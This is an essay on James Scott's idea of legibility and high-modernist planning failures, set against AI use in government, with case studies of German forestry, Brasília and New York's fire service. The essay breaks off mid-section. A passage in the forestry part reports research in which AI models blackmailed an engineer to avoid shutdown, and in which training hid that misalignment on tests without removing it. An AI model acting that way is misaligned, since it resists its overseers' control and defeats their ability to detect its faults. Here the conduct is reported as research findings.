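# Legibility and High-Modernist Planning Failures in AI-Mediated Government

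## Legibility, high modernism and AI in government

Legibility is the degree to which an authority can read, compare and act on people, land or activity from its own records. The political scientist James C. Scott built a history of modern government around the idea in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), arguing that states simplify the societies and landscapes they rule so that officials can administer them from a distance. This is usually ordinary and useful. But some very large schemes based on such simplifications, including Soviet collective farms and the forced villages of Tanzania, ended in disaster. Scott attributes these failures to planners shutting out practical knowledge their plans depended on.

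Government agencies now use AI systems to sort files, assess households and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Like high-modernist planners, these systems work from records and toward measurable goals, which raises the question of whether they will fail in the same way. But Scott's argument was much narrower than the phrase "seeing like a state", which could describe almost any software that puts people into categories.

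### Why states want surnames, maps and standard measures

Rulers before the modern period knew little about how many subjects they had, what those subjects owned, or what their fields yielded. Locals knew, but their ways of naming and measuring made sense mainly to other locals. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), which revisits his book's main ideas, Scott illustrates this with a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several neighboring towns have a Durham Road of their own. Each name indicates where the road goes, which is what the people who use it most want to know, but an ambulance dispatcher can do very little with it. The state's name, Route 77, works for any stranger, and Scott does not treat it as a mistake.

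Surnames spread for much the same reason. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. Neighbors needed only a given name, with a trade or a father's name added where necessary, but a tax collector or recruiting officer needed more. When Florence took a census in 1427 to organize its revenue and manpower, surnames were less common farther from the officials who wanted them. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate.

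Weights and measures mattered even more, because food and taxes depended on them. Scott, drawing on other historians, notes that the *pinte* held 0.93 liters in eighteenth-century Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Irish smallholders spoke of a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows", which was a better guide to whether a family would eat than acreage. But a minister trying to relieve a food shortage could not add up such units or compare prices across districts. Tenants also had something to gain from a standard measure, because a lord who insisted on heaped bushels of grain instead of level ones could raise rents by 25% without changing the customary number of bushels.

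Scott calls the products of this work state simplifications. Officials choose a common unit or category, such as a size class of tree or a type of job, assign every case to a category, and add up the cases. All cases in the same category then count as alike. The resulting facts are written, static, aggregate and standardized, and they cover only matters of official interest. Assigning a category discards a lot of detail. For example, someone who works for relatives and takes part of the pay in food has to be recorded as either employed or not employed. Even trained coders at France's statistical office disagreed on up to 20% of occupational categories.

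Scott accepts that state records must simplify. He compares them to abridged maps, and a city map that left nothing out would be as large as the city. State records differ from ordinary maps because the state has the power to enforce them. Officials draw up a cadastral map, for instance, to record who owes tax on which plot, but because courts enforce its categories, the map ends up determining who owns the plot. Imposed legibility means changing people or places to fit an authority's records, and Scott thinks modern states have a standing tendency toward it.

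The records often omit local knowledge, which Scott calls *metis*, a Greek word he uses for the practical knowledge people gain by experience in one place or trade. Much of it is hard to write down. The captain of a large ship crosses the ocean using general rules of navigation, then hands control to a harbor pilot, who knows the sandbars, currents and traffic of one port and would be much less useful in another. Formal organizations also depend on knowledge missing from their rulebooks, which is why workers in a work-to-rule strike can nearly halt production by following every rule to the letter. Scott admits that local knowledge often comes with local domination. The economist Brad DeLong, replying in Cato Unbound (2010), pressed the point with the example of a late Roman landlord whose hired men beat tenants while the emperor could do little about it.

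### Four conditions for disaster

Scott's explanation of catastrophe needs more than legibility. It has four elements, and Scott holds that a full-fledged disaster takes all of them:

- the administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning the simplifications themselves;
- a high-modernist ideology, Scott's name for strong confidence that scientific reason allows planners to redesign society and nature from above;
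- an authoritarian state, willing and able to use the full weight of its coercive power to carry out the designs;
- a civil society too weak to resist them, often because of war, revolution or economic collapse.

Scott calls the simplifications, on their own, "unremarkable tools of modern statecraft". The US Centers for Disease Control made illness legible through a network of sample hospitals, which is how it first identified Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. In May 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, then under Nazi occupation, produced a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents, and the map guided the round-ups that followed. Scott comments that the same information could in principle have been used to feed those people. High modernism is not lethal by itself either, and Scott thinks it could spur reform in parliamentary states where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

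Scott's four conditions explain how a government comes to force a bad plan on millions of people, but not why the plan is bad. He explains that separately, arguing that any formal scheme depends on informal practices it cannot create and fails to the degree that it ignores or suppresses them. In a country with working courts, a free press and elections, an AI system adds mostly to the first condition, so on Scott's terms nobody should expect a benefits algorithm to cause a famine. But his argument about informal practices applies to a benefits office in a democracy as much as to a collective farm, and the failures it predicts in the benefits office are smaller and probably easier to miss.

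### AI in administration in late 2026

In April 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget released an unusually detailed inventory of 3,611 AI uses across 56 federal agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 1,757 and the number of uses that agencies had deployed or piloted as 1,818. The real growth may be smaller. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives roughly 2,133 for 2024, which would make the rise 69% rather than 105%, and attributes part of it to wider reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told FedScoop that the jump probably reflected better reporting, new uses and also NASA, which had gone from about 18 reported uses to 425. A count like this also gives a chatbot the same weight as a model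 that helps decide who receives a pension.

Officials and vendors use the word AI for two different things. In simple automation, a programmer writes a rule and the computer applies it. In machine learning, the programmer typically supplies past cases with the right answers, and the system adjusts its internal weights until its own answers come close. Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence and the state* that AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s built rule-based systems, while today the term usually refers to neural networks, which learn from data.

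The difference matters because several of the best-known scandals in automated government needed no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income over fortnights. Michigan's MiDAS system used fixed rules to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud. These cases are good evidence about what happens when an agency automates a bad rule and stops checking the results, but much weaker evidence about learned models, which can pick up details that no rule-writer thought of and are harder for officials to inspect. Many new systems combine fixed rules with learned models. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), a trade-press report from July, describes a rebuilt labor-claims platform in Kansas that transcribes calls and adjudicates some claims automatically, leaving staff the cases that need judgment.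 Transcribing the calls takes a learned model, though fixed rules can adjudicate simple claims.

The most familiar kind of AI in administration is the risk score, a number or class that an agency computes from data about a person or household and uses to decide whom to pay, inspect or investigate. Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, is similar, but it assesses poverty to determine who qualifies for social support rather than predicting wrongdoing as a fraud score would. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarizes a 2026 case study of SISFOH by the management scholars Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, who argue that such systems not only deliver an existing policy efficiently but also change how a government defines poverty and who it thinks deserves help. Their argument is about imposed legibility, although one case study cannot establish how common the effect is.

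Other systems classify images. Törnberg and colleagues cite a face-recognition product that US police were using by 2023 and whose database held more than 30 billion faces. Civilian agencies seem to be at an earlier stage in their use of satellite data, which CDO Magazine lists among "emerging" uses in its coverage of the 2025 federal inventory. Images matter to the comparison with Scott because a camera records things that no official thought to put on a form.

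Governments have begun using language models, AI systems trained on text that can read, summarize, classify and write documents, to handle paperwork. Robles (2026) reported on 30 November, in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*, that the US health department was testing AI on public-records requests, work that is mostly reading files. Britain launched GOV.UK Chat for the general public in May. According to the Government Digital Service (2026), it points users to the original guidance, does not try to give advice, and filters out personal information. Such a tool answers questions about the rules without deciding anyone's case, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of failure Scott described.

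Claims processing is a better candidate. In July, officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace human claims processors, while Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some of the department's employees had reported incorrect information from the claims tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). These secondhand complaints don't show how often the tools are wrong, but they do suggest that some staff can still recognize a wrong answer.

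Agents, which carry out a series of steps with little or no human intervention, are the newest kind of AI in government. The United Arab Emirates has the most sweeping plan. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). In September the cabinet approved a system of 32 AI advisors that analyze policies and legislation and make recommendations (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*).

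The Emirati plan is high-modernist in some respects. It covers whole sectors at once, and the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it, so a minister who finds that a service works worse with agents has a reason to keep quiet. However, the plan calls for a phased rollout, with performance and impact assessed continuously. There are no results yet, so the announcement is evidence only of what the government intends.

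American agencies are moving less uniformly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) credits Virginia's use of AI agents to review regulatory documents with cutting permit processing times by nearly 80% and finding more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. It also reports that more than half of federal agencies plan agent pilots, while less than a third have an oversight framework. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October that staff and budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Rojas attached conditions, including minimal privileges for the agents and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event favored keeping humans in the loop. For now, the law may require human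 involvement in decisions about benefits. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, judges that AI is technically able to process claims but notes that a public official must still legally answer for each decision.

### From a simplified record to an uncorrected error

Scott never sets the failure out as a sequence, but the parts of the argument fit together as a chain of six steps:

1. Officials simplify a record, keeping what serves their purpose and dropping the rest.
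2. An agency or its AI system maximizes an objective on that record. An administrative objective is a measurable goal, such as timber revenue or recovered overpayments, and it usually relies on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the authority cares about.
3. The authority changes the world to fit the record, as German foresters did when they replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species.
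4. People respond to the measure. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, as a proxy for size, and peasants built houses with fewer of both.
5. Local knowledge disappears, because the people who held it leave or because the rules no longer let them use it.
6. Errors go uncorrected. In a court or a government office, Scott observes, a mistake in an official document can outweigh a truth that nobody recorded.

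Almost every office performs the first two steps, mostly without harm. The last two probably do the most to turn a mistake into a disaster, because the people with local knowledge are often the ones who would have noticed that something was wrong. Rojas's remark about staffing is therefore relevant here, even though it concerned agents in general and not welfare decisions. An agency that cuts its experienced staff while it automates may be taking the fifth step unintentionally.

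The comparison between high-modernist planning and AI in government needs more support than a wrong decision by a computer, because clerks make wrong decisions too. Much better evidence would be a case in which the proxy improved while the thing it stood for got worse, and in which people on the spot knew a fact missing from the record but could not act on it. If the diagnosis is right, results should improve when officials get back some discretion to depart from a rule or score in a particular case, or when the missing fact is added to the record. Ideally, somebody would compare offices under the same law and budget, some with the AI system and some without.

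Several findings would count against the comparison. AI systems might make fewer mistakes than officials working from the same files, or might use the details that forms leave out. Either would break the chain at its first step. It would break at the last step if affected people could get errors reversed quickly. The harm might also come from another source, since a legislature that wants to cut benefits can do so with clerks and paper. And the local discretion that a system displaces may have been corrupt or prejudiced, as in DeLong's example.

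Scott selected his historical cases to explain failure, so they show how such schemes go wrong but not how often. He cut a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the large American regional development project, to save space. Early results from AI deployments are also hard to interpret. By Scott's account, the German production forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century before they declined, so faster permits in Virginia are consistent with either lasting success or eventual failure.

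## German scientific forestry and the cost of a narrow objective

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony were running short of wood. Felling had degraded many of the old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, and the regrowth was weaker than foresters had hoped. The shortage threatened the crown's revenue and might also drive peasants who needed firewood to poach on a large scale. Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters developed scientific forestry, a set of methods for measuring a forest, predicting its yield and planning its felling decades ahead. Scott uses the story as a parable for what states later did to cities, farms and villages. The story also contains a claim about how trees grow, and foresters have measured German trees for long enough to test it.

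### From counted nails to planted rows

Foresters had previously divided a forest into plots, one for each year the trees took to mature, and cut one plot a year. They assumed that plots of equal size would yield equal amounts of wood. The maps were poor and the valuable large trees were unevenly distributed, so revenue was hard to predict.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt to measure a forest more precisely. His assistants walked side by side through a carefully surveyed sample plot, carrying nails in five colors, one for each size class of tree, and marked every tree with the nail for its size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could work out the number of trees in each class by subtracting the nails left over. If the assistants started with 500 red nails and came back with 380, the plot held 120 trees of that size. He had chosen the plot to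 be representative, so foresters could scale the count up to the whole forest.

Mathematicians then estimated the volume of wood in each tree by treating its trunk as a cone, whose volume is a third of its base area times its height. A trunk 40 centimeters across at the base and 30 meters tall would hold about 1.26 cubic meters, and 120 such trunks would hold about 151. The mathematicians checked their estimates against sample trees and defined a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, for each size class. Foresters then compiled yield tables, which listed the wood to expect from trees of a given size and age under normal growing conditions. With a table, a price and a few field checks, an official could estimate a forest's stock, growth and revenue from an office.

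After describing the forest in tables, the foresters began to rebuild it to match them. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Crews with little training could now follow written rules, merchants could buy logs of uniform size, and foresters could test fertilizer or weeding on nearly identical stands. They favored the Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and gives valuable wood. They had first planted it to revive exhausted mixed forests, but the first harvests were so profitable that few foresters tried to bring the mixture back. About three-quarters of the old forests had been broadleaf, and conifers largely replaced them.

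The plan never fully met even its own goals. Fires, storms and insects interfered with it, and people living nearby kept grazing animals and taking firewood.

### The uses and users outside the accounts

Scott says, with what he admits is slight exaggeration, that the crown saw a forest as a single number, the annual revenue its timber could bring in. Peasants, by contrast, used leaves as fodder and thatch, fruit as food for themselves and their animals, and twigs and branches for bedding, fencing, hop poles and kindling. They used bark and roots for medicines and tanning, and made resin from sap. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia recommends elm for mill wheels, pumps, coffins and hatmakers' blocks, and its leaves for feeding cattle when hay was expensive. People also hunted, fished, trapped, made charcoal, worshipped and hid in the forest. Officials paid attention to these activities mainly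 when they counted as poaching.

Leaving such uses out of the accounts did little harm while the old forest stood, because peasants could carry on as before. But the dense spruce planted in its place offered little grazing, fruit or fodder, and Scott calls the change a disaster for the peasants who had depended on them. Because the accounts recorded the timber gains but not the peasants' losses, nobody can now say with much confidence which were larger.

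The accounts also left out things that timber depends on. Dead wood and fallen leaves feed the soil, and so do the insects, fungi and animals that live in them. Even a forester who cared only about timber would have had a reason to protect the soil, if later harvests mattered enough.

### How an interest rate shrinks later harvests

In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann published a formula for the value of bare forest land, which economists still use:

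$$L = \frac{pV(T)e^{-rT} - c}{1 - e^{-rT}}$$

$L$ is the value today of a hectare on which the owner will grow and cut trees forever. $T$ is the rotation, the number of years between planting and felling, and $V(T)$ is the volume of wood on the hectare at that age. The owner receives $p$ per cubic meter after felling costs and pays $c$ for planting at the start of each rotation. The yearly interest rate is $r$, and the factor $e^{-rT}$, where $e$ is about 2.718, converts money received in $T$ years into its value today. The numerator is therefore the profit from one rotation, and dividing it by $1 - e^{-rT}$ gives the total over an endless series of rotations.

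The formula uses the same $V(T)$ for every rotation, so a forester who applies it as written assumes that the soil will never get worse.

Suppose the forester correctly expects every harvest after the first to be 20% smaller. With an 80-year rotation and 3% interest, the discount factor over one rotation, $e^{-rT}$, is $e^{-2.4}$, or about 0.091. The first harvest then accounts for about 91% of the present value of all harvests, and the later ones for the remaining 9%. Losing a fifth of that 9% lowers the total by only about 1.8%. Even if the land never grew another tree after the first felling, the total would fall by only 9%. A planting method that raised the first harvest by 2% would make up for a 20% loss in all the later ones.

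These percentages depend on the interest rate, and at a rate of 1% the same damage would lower the total by about 9%. They also leave out planting costs. If a harvest is worth 20 times the cost of planting, the value of the land falls by about 4% rather than 1.8%, because the owner pays the full planting cost whatever the trees yield. Still, an owner who maximizes land value at a 3% rate has very little reason to pay to protect the soil for a second generation of trees.

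However, discounting can't explain the first plantations, because foresters had begun planting in rows decades before Faustmann published. Their stated aim was the greatest constant volume of wood, so a 20% fall would matter just as much however late it came. But with an 80-year rotation, no one could measure the fall until long after the people who planted the trees had retired. This delay was probably the bigger problem at first, and discounting gave later owners a reason to continue the same practice.

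### Did the second generation grow worse?

The forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, wrote that the damage took about a century to show clearly. Many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation and surprisingly badly in the second. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, growth commonly dropped by one or two site classes, the grades foresters use for productivity, and Plochmann put the loss of production at 20 to 30%. Scott attributes the first generation's growth to soil that the old mixed forest had built up over a long time. Foresters cleared dead wood and underbrush, which removed the litter that makes new soil, though he admits that nobody entirely understands the processes involved.

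Some German foresters warned in the 1880s, well before Plochmann, that pure stands were impoverishing the soil and spreading disease. The Saxon finance ministry later commissioned a 190-page study of falling and stalled spruce growth in the state's forests, Wiedemann's (1925) *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen*. By then, the officials responsible for revenue had evidently noticed the losses. The study dealt with middle and lower altitudes, whereas spruce in Central Europe grows naturally in cool mountains. Some of the trouble may therefore have come from planting spruce in the wrong places rather than from planting it in pure stands.

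Other foresters opposed monoculture because they thought it inefficient. Henrik Hesselman, a botanist who became director of the Swedish Institute of Experimental Forestry, wanted the largest timber yield the land could sustain. After traveling through continental forests in 1921, he argued that mixing beech with conifers improved the humus and kept the soil fertile. He compared the trees of "mathematical" forestry to soldiers in straight lines and described them as lifeless and unprofitable. He still recommended clearcutting in northern Sweden, where he believed the soil needed sunlight to release its nitrogen.

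People like Hesselman complicate Scott's story. Hesselman shared the planners' objective and their faith in science but disagreed with them about how trees grow. Scott credits German foresters with trying to repair the damage. They put up nest boxes to replace hollow trees, brought back spiders, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after. But they kept planting a single species, and the results were mixed.

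The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from experimental plots that foresters have measured since the 1870s. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests* (2018), took wood cores from trees at 41 such sites in southern Germany, 13 of them spruce. Every stand was even-aged and contained a single species, as the scientific foresters had wanted, so if monoculture reliably ruined growth, the damage should show there. The stands' volume growth has instead risen by between 29% and 100% since 1900. The researchers attribute this mainly to rising temperatures and longer growing seasons.

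Another spruce experiment gave a similar result. *Zum Wachstum der Fichte unter veränderten Umweltbedingungen* reports on eight plots on very fertile land, where the stock of wood reached 1,485 cubic meters per hectare. That is 40% more than the 1,062 given in the Bavarian yield table, whereas Scott's account would suggest a shortfall.

The gain in volume, 29 to 100%, overstated the gain in biomass, which was 20 to 76%. Pretzsch and colleagues found that the wood had become 8 to 12% less dense since 1900, which they attributed mainly to longer growing seasons and the fertilizing effect of deposits from the air. Less dense wood is weaker and holds less energy and carbon, and wind can more easily bring down a tree of a given diameter. Cubic meters, the unit used in scientific forestry's tables, had therefore become a poorer measure of what buyers wanted from a tree.

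Faster growth on the plots also doesn't prove that the soil was healthy. If spruce had lowered a site's fertility by 20% while a warmer climate raised growth by 50%, growth would still be 20% higher than before, and anyone looking only at the total would miss the loss. The plots don't include mixed stands for comparison, and the researchers could sample only stands that had survived. A proper test would follow two generations of spruce on the same soil, next to a mixed stand in the same weather.

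Peasants had also changed the soil. *Growth dynamics in a changing environment* lists grazing, litter raking, felling and fertilization among the ways people have long altered forests. Litter raking, the gathering of fallen leaves and needles, often for animal bedding, removed nutrients from the forest year after year. Past raking could therefore explain poor growth in one generation of trees, and the end of raking could explain good growth in the next.

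The evidence suggests that second-generation decline occurred on some sites, probably more often on low-lying ones. It doesn't support Scott's stronger suggestion that steep decline follows once spruce has used up the old forest's soil.

### Monoculture, drought and beetles

Scott also claimed that uniform forests are fragile. Trees of the same age and species tend to fall in the same storm, and they are an ideal habitat for pests that specialize in them. In a mixed forest, a disease that kills the oaks may not affect the lindens. A forest could be fragile in this way and still grow quickly for a century.

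Evidence since 2018 supports this claim much more strongly. Germany's fourth national forest inventory, whose main results appear in *Der Wald in Deutschland*, compares the forests of 2022 with those of 2012. The area of spruce fell by 17% and its stock of wood by 16%. An average of 56 million cubic meters of spruce was lost from the living stock each year, 62% of it to storms, drought, insects and other disasters. The Thünen-Institut, which coordinates the inventory for the federal government, reports in *Älter, vielfältiger, aber keine CO2-Senke mehr* (2024) that in 2020 alone foresters had to cut 60.1 million cubic meters of damaged timber of all kinds that they had not planned to fell, nearly three-quarters of everything they cut that year.

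Wood growth across all German forests was 16% lower than in the previous inventory. The Thünen-Institut attributes the drop to climate-related damage, the loss of fast-growing spruce and the increasing age of the trees, so it isn't evidence of exhausted soil. In Saxony, where scientific forestry began and where Wiedemann later studied its problems, the state environment ministry similarly attributes the decline of spruce and pine mainly to storms from 2017 onward and years of drought (SMEKUL, 2024).

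Climate and monoculture multiplied each other's effects on the spruce, so no calculation can assign a fixed share of the dead trees to each. Foresters did not cause the drought by planting spruce, but they did determine how many trees of this vulnerable species were standing when it came. Other species suffered too. Pine lost 41,000 hectares, and beech and oak, both native broadleaf trees, have shown signs of drought stress since the survey.

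The inventory classifies 75% of Germany's spruce forest as mixed, but this is weaker evidence for climate as the main cause than it seems. The inventory counts a forest as mixed if at least two genera each cover 10% of its area, so a stand with nine parts spruce to one part beech qualifies. It also covers only the spruce forest that was left in 2022. If pure stands died at a higher rate, the remaining forest would look more mixed for that reason alone.

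German foresters have more or less conceded that monoculture was a mistake. They now generally aim for mixed stands of different ages, partly to spread the risk of trees dying. Conversion is slow. Knocke (2025) simulated 17,551 inventory plots in northern Germany up to 2062, with management that followed official guidance to convert pure stands. In the simulation, mortality doubled for some species, and about 40% of the forest was still monoculture at the end. The problem may stay hidden in the timber market for a while longer. *The future of the German spruce*, a short trade-press report from Timber-Online, forecasts plenty of spruce until 2035 and then a steep fall, with stocks and supply halved from 2050.

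### When a proxy leaves something out

The forestry case is an example of a general problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its minimum.

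The proof is short. Suppose the system has settled and one omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, and the system could spend them on an attribute that does count. The score would go up, so the system had not reached its best state after all. The argument needs several assumptions:

- All the attributes draw on a shared constraint, so that giving up some of one makes room for more of another.
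- Welfare and the proxy both vary continuously, and each rises whenever an attribute it includes rises.
- Every attribute has a lower limit.
- The system keeps optimizing the same proxy until it can't raise it any further.

In a simple model, a manager divides 10 units of a resource between timber and soil, and welfare is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. The square roots give diminishing returns, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Welfare is 4 with one unit in timber and nine in soil (√1 + √9), and it rises to 4.47 at an equal split (√5 + √5). It then falls, returning to 4 at nine units of timber and reaching 3.16 (√10) at ten. Timber increases the whole way, so a manager who watches only timber cannot tell when to stop.

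In this example, neglecting the soil lowers welfare to about 29% below the best possible level, which is a bad but limited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must always lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The loss in the timber example stays limited because neither soil nor its square root can fall below zero, so the second condition isn't met.

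Their own illustration is a website that ranks content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective because the others are hard to measure. In the simulation, total welfare rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the designer picks.

German forestry matches some of these assumptions better than others. Spruce did compete with oak, undergrowth and pasture for the same land and light. But weather and peasants interfered, so the foresters never came close to full optimization. Nor did the objective stay fixed once officials began to worry about falling growth. The theorem also treats timber and soil as rivals, whereas in a real forest poor soil eventually means less timber. A patient planner would therefore look after the soil. At 3% interest over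 80 years, however, future timber counts for so little that this reason nearly disappears, and the forest behaves much more like the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the system can do better if it is designed to leave the omitted attributes alone or to let people keep revising its objective.

Later theory suggests that an objective can produce bad results even if it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that is correct except that it adds a small reward for reaching an intermediate state, one that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. In its example, reaching the goal gives a large reward, but a very long period without reward follows each time. If the intermediate state gives just a twentieth as much, a system that maximizes its average reward will stay there forever and never go on to the goal. Forestry offers a loose parallel.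 Neat rows were originally a means of managing timber, but Scott reports that tidiness became a standard in itself and that forest guards got into trouble if their section looked unkempt.

In a recent experiment on language models, a score improved without the broader quality it was meant to track. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a first attempt to fix this by training a model on cases like those in the test. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant had not taken the unethical option. The rate of bad behavior, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%.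 Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses lowered it to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those cases.

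This is milder than the theorem's result, in which the omitted attributes fall to their minimum. Here they only failed to improve, and the experiment does not establish that they were competing with the test score for anything. The researchers also found that training did carry over when they wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, though these look quite unlike a test where the AI itself has to act. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit.

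## Planned cities and computer-modelled city services

The flaws in the foresters' plan to grow spruce in rows took about a century to appear. Omissions in a city plan appear much sooner because residents can start working around the plan as soon as they move in, as they did in Brasília, probably the purest high-modernist city. The New York fire department of the 1970s is a closer precedent for AI in government, because its analysts worked from a budget, a large set of records and a measure of performance rather than a vision of an ideal city.

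### Brasília, a city without street corners

Brazil inaugurated Brasília as its capital in 1960. Lucio Costa drew the master plan and Oscar Niemeyer designed the architecture. Both followed Le Corbusier, the leading figure in CIAM, an international congress of modernist architects. In *The Modernist City*, the anthropologist James Holston calls Brasília the most complete example of CIAM's principles ever built. The congress's main manifesto, the Athens Charter, reduced city life to housing, work, recreation and traffic, and a later meeting added a public core for government and civic activities. Planners were to put these functions in separate zones connected by roads.

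In Costa's plan, two speedways cross. Large residential blocks called superblocks line one, and workplaces line the other. A lake and a green belt around the city provide recreation. The residential speedway has 14 lanes, and neither road has traffic lights. Traffic circles replace street corners, so there is nowhere that cars must stop for pedestrians, and Holston observes that everyone who can drive does.

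Costa also had a social aim. Ministers and their chauffeurs would live in the same superblocks, and since the state controlled construction, nobody would profit much from a better address. Holston describes the underlying theory as a belief that if architects changed the buildings, society would have to change too.

Costa's plan for Brasília never uses the Portuguese word for street. It places strips of shops between the superblocks, with entrances and display windows facing the gardens and a service road at the back for deliveries. But the first residents were mostly civil servants from older Brazilian cities, where people shop and meet on the street. They ignored the garden entrances and turned the backs of the shops into storefronts. The service roads soon had window-shopping, loitering, clashing signs and litter. Most of the garden sides were still undeveloped when Holston photographed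 them in 1980.

Some planners blamed the city's unfinished state, which they said had kept residents from appreciating the whole design. An administrator told Holston that the planning agency had lost control of the shops because it lacked the money to develop them itself. In the newer northern half of the city, architects broke the strips into separate pavilions, raised them several feet and set them about 25 feet back from the curb. A later shopping complex had blank walls facing the road. The planners treated the shopkeepers' actions as a lapse in enforcement, although those actions had shown what the design left out.

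Zoning produced similar workarounds. Architexturez describes small family-run guesthouses that have opened outside the zone Costa reserved for hotels. Such workarounds show what people missed, but they are a poor guide to how people judge the city as a whole. Early residents called the malaise of living there *brasilite*, but someone can miss street corners and still prefer a superblock to the likely alternative. Architizer's *In Defense of Brasília* argues that the city is no less workable than Los Angeles and no more segregated by class than Rio. That is one critic's opinion, but comparing Brasília with real cities is fairer than comparing it with an ideal one.

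Brasília's most serious failure was in housing the people who built it. The plan provided homes for officials, but many of the construction workers, who had come from all over Brazil, stayed on in squatter settlements and satellite towns that the government then had to recognize. Scott, drawing on Holston, reports that by 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in settlements the planners had never anticipated, while the planned city held less than half of its intended 557,000 people. The settlements housed many of the workers the planned city relied on.

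The exclusion of the builders looks like a political decision about who had a right to live in the planned city. The superblock design did not prevent builders from living there, and the city was far below its intended population, although part of the northern half was still unbuilt. The unused garden entrances are a clearer case of a fault in the plan's form.

### Jane Jacobs's explanation of street life

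*The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), by the New York writer and campaigner Jane Jacobs, offers a theory of what such plans destroy. She argued that a street with homes, workplaces, shops and bars has people on it at most hours, because each use brings them out at a different time. Shopkeepers and regulars notice trouble and have a reason to stop it. Their presence makes strangers feel safe enough to walk there, and the strangers' spending keeps the shops open, so safety and trade support each other without anyone having to organize them.

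Separating the uses breaks the loop, because a district containing only offices empties in the evening and many of its restaurants can't survive on lunch customers alone. Jacobs also wanted short blocks, which give people more routes past more doors, and some old buildings, whose low rents let new businesses start. A land-use map can record a shop, but not that its owner watches the sidewalk until ten at night. A planner who judges a street by how orderly it looks on a drawing may therefore remove the mixture of uses that keeps it safe.

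The Brasília storefronts support Jacobs's theory about trade, since shops moved to the side where people passed. They provide little evidence about safety. Testing that part of her theory would require crime figures from streets that differ in their mix of uses but not in wealth. Architizer objects that Jacobs avoids the question of capitalism, and that Greenwich Village, the neighborhood she made famous, did not emerge organically. The South Bronx is a harder case for her theory because it had density, old buildings and plenty of people outdoors in 1970, yet fire destroyed much of it within the decade. Some planned housing plots have also shown that planning from above isn't always harmful.

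### How New York modelled its fire service

In 1968 New York's mayor, John Lindsay, formed a partnership with the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organization that had grown out of military analysis for the US Air Force. The partnership's fire project ran until September 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives the fullest account from the modellers' side, and Kolesar was on the team. Alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 with almost no increase in firefighting resources, and some fire companies (each the crew of a single engine or ladder truck) were answering more than 8,000 a year.

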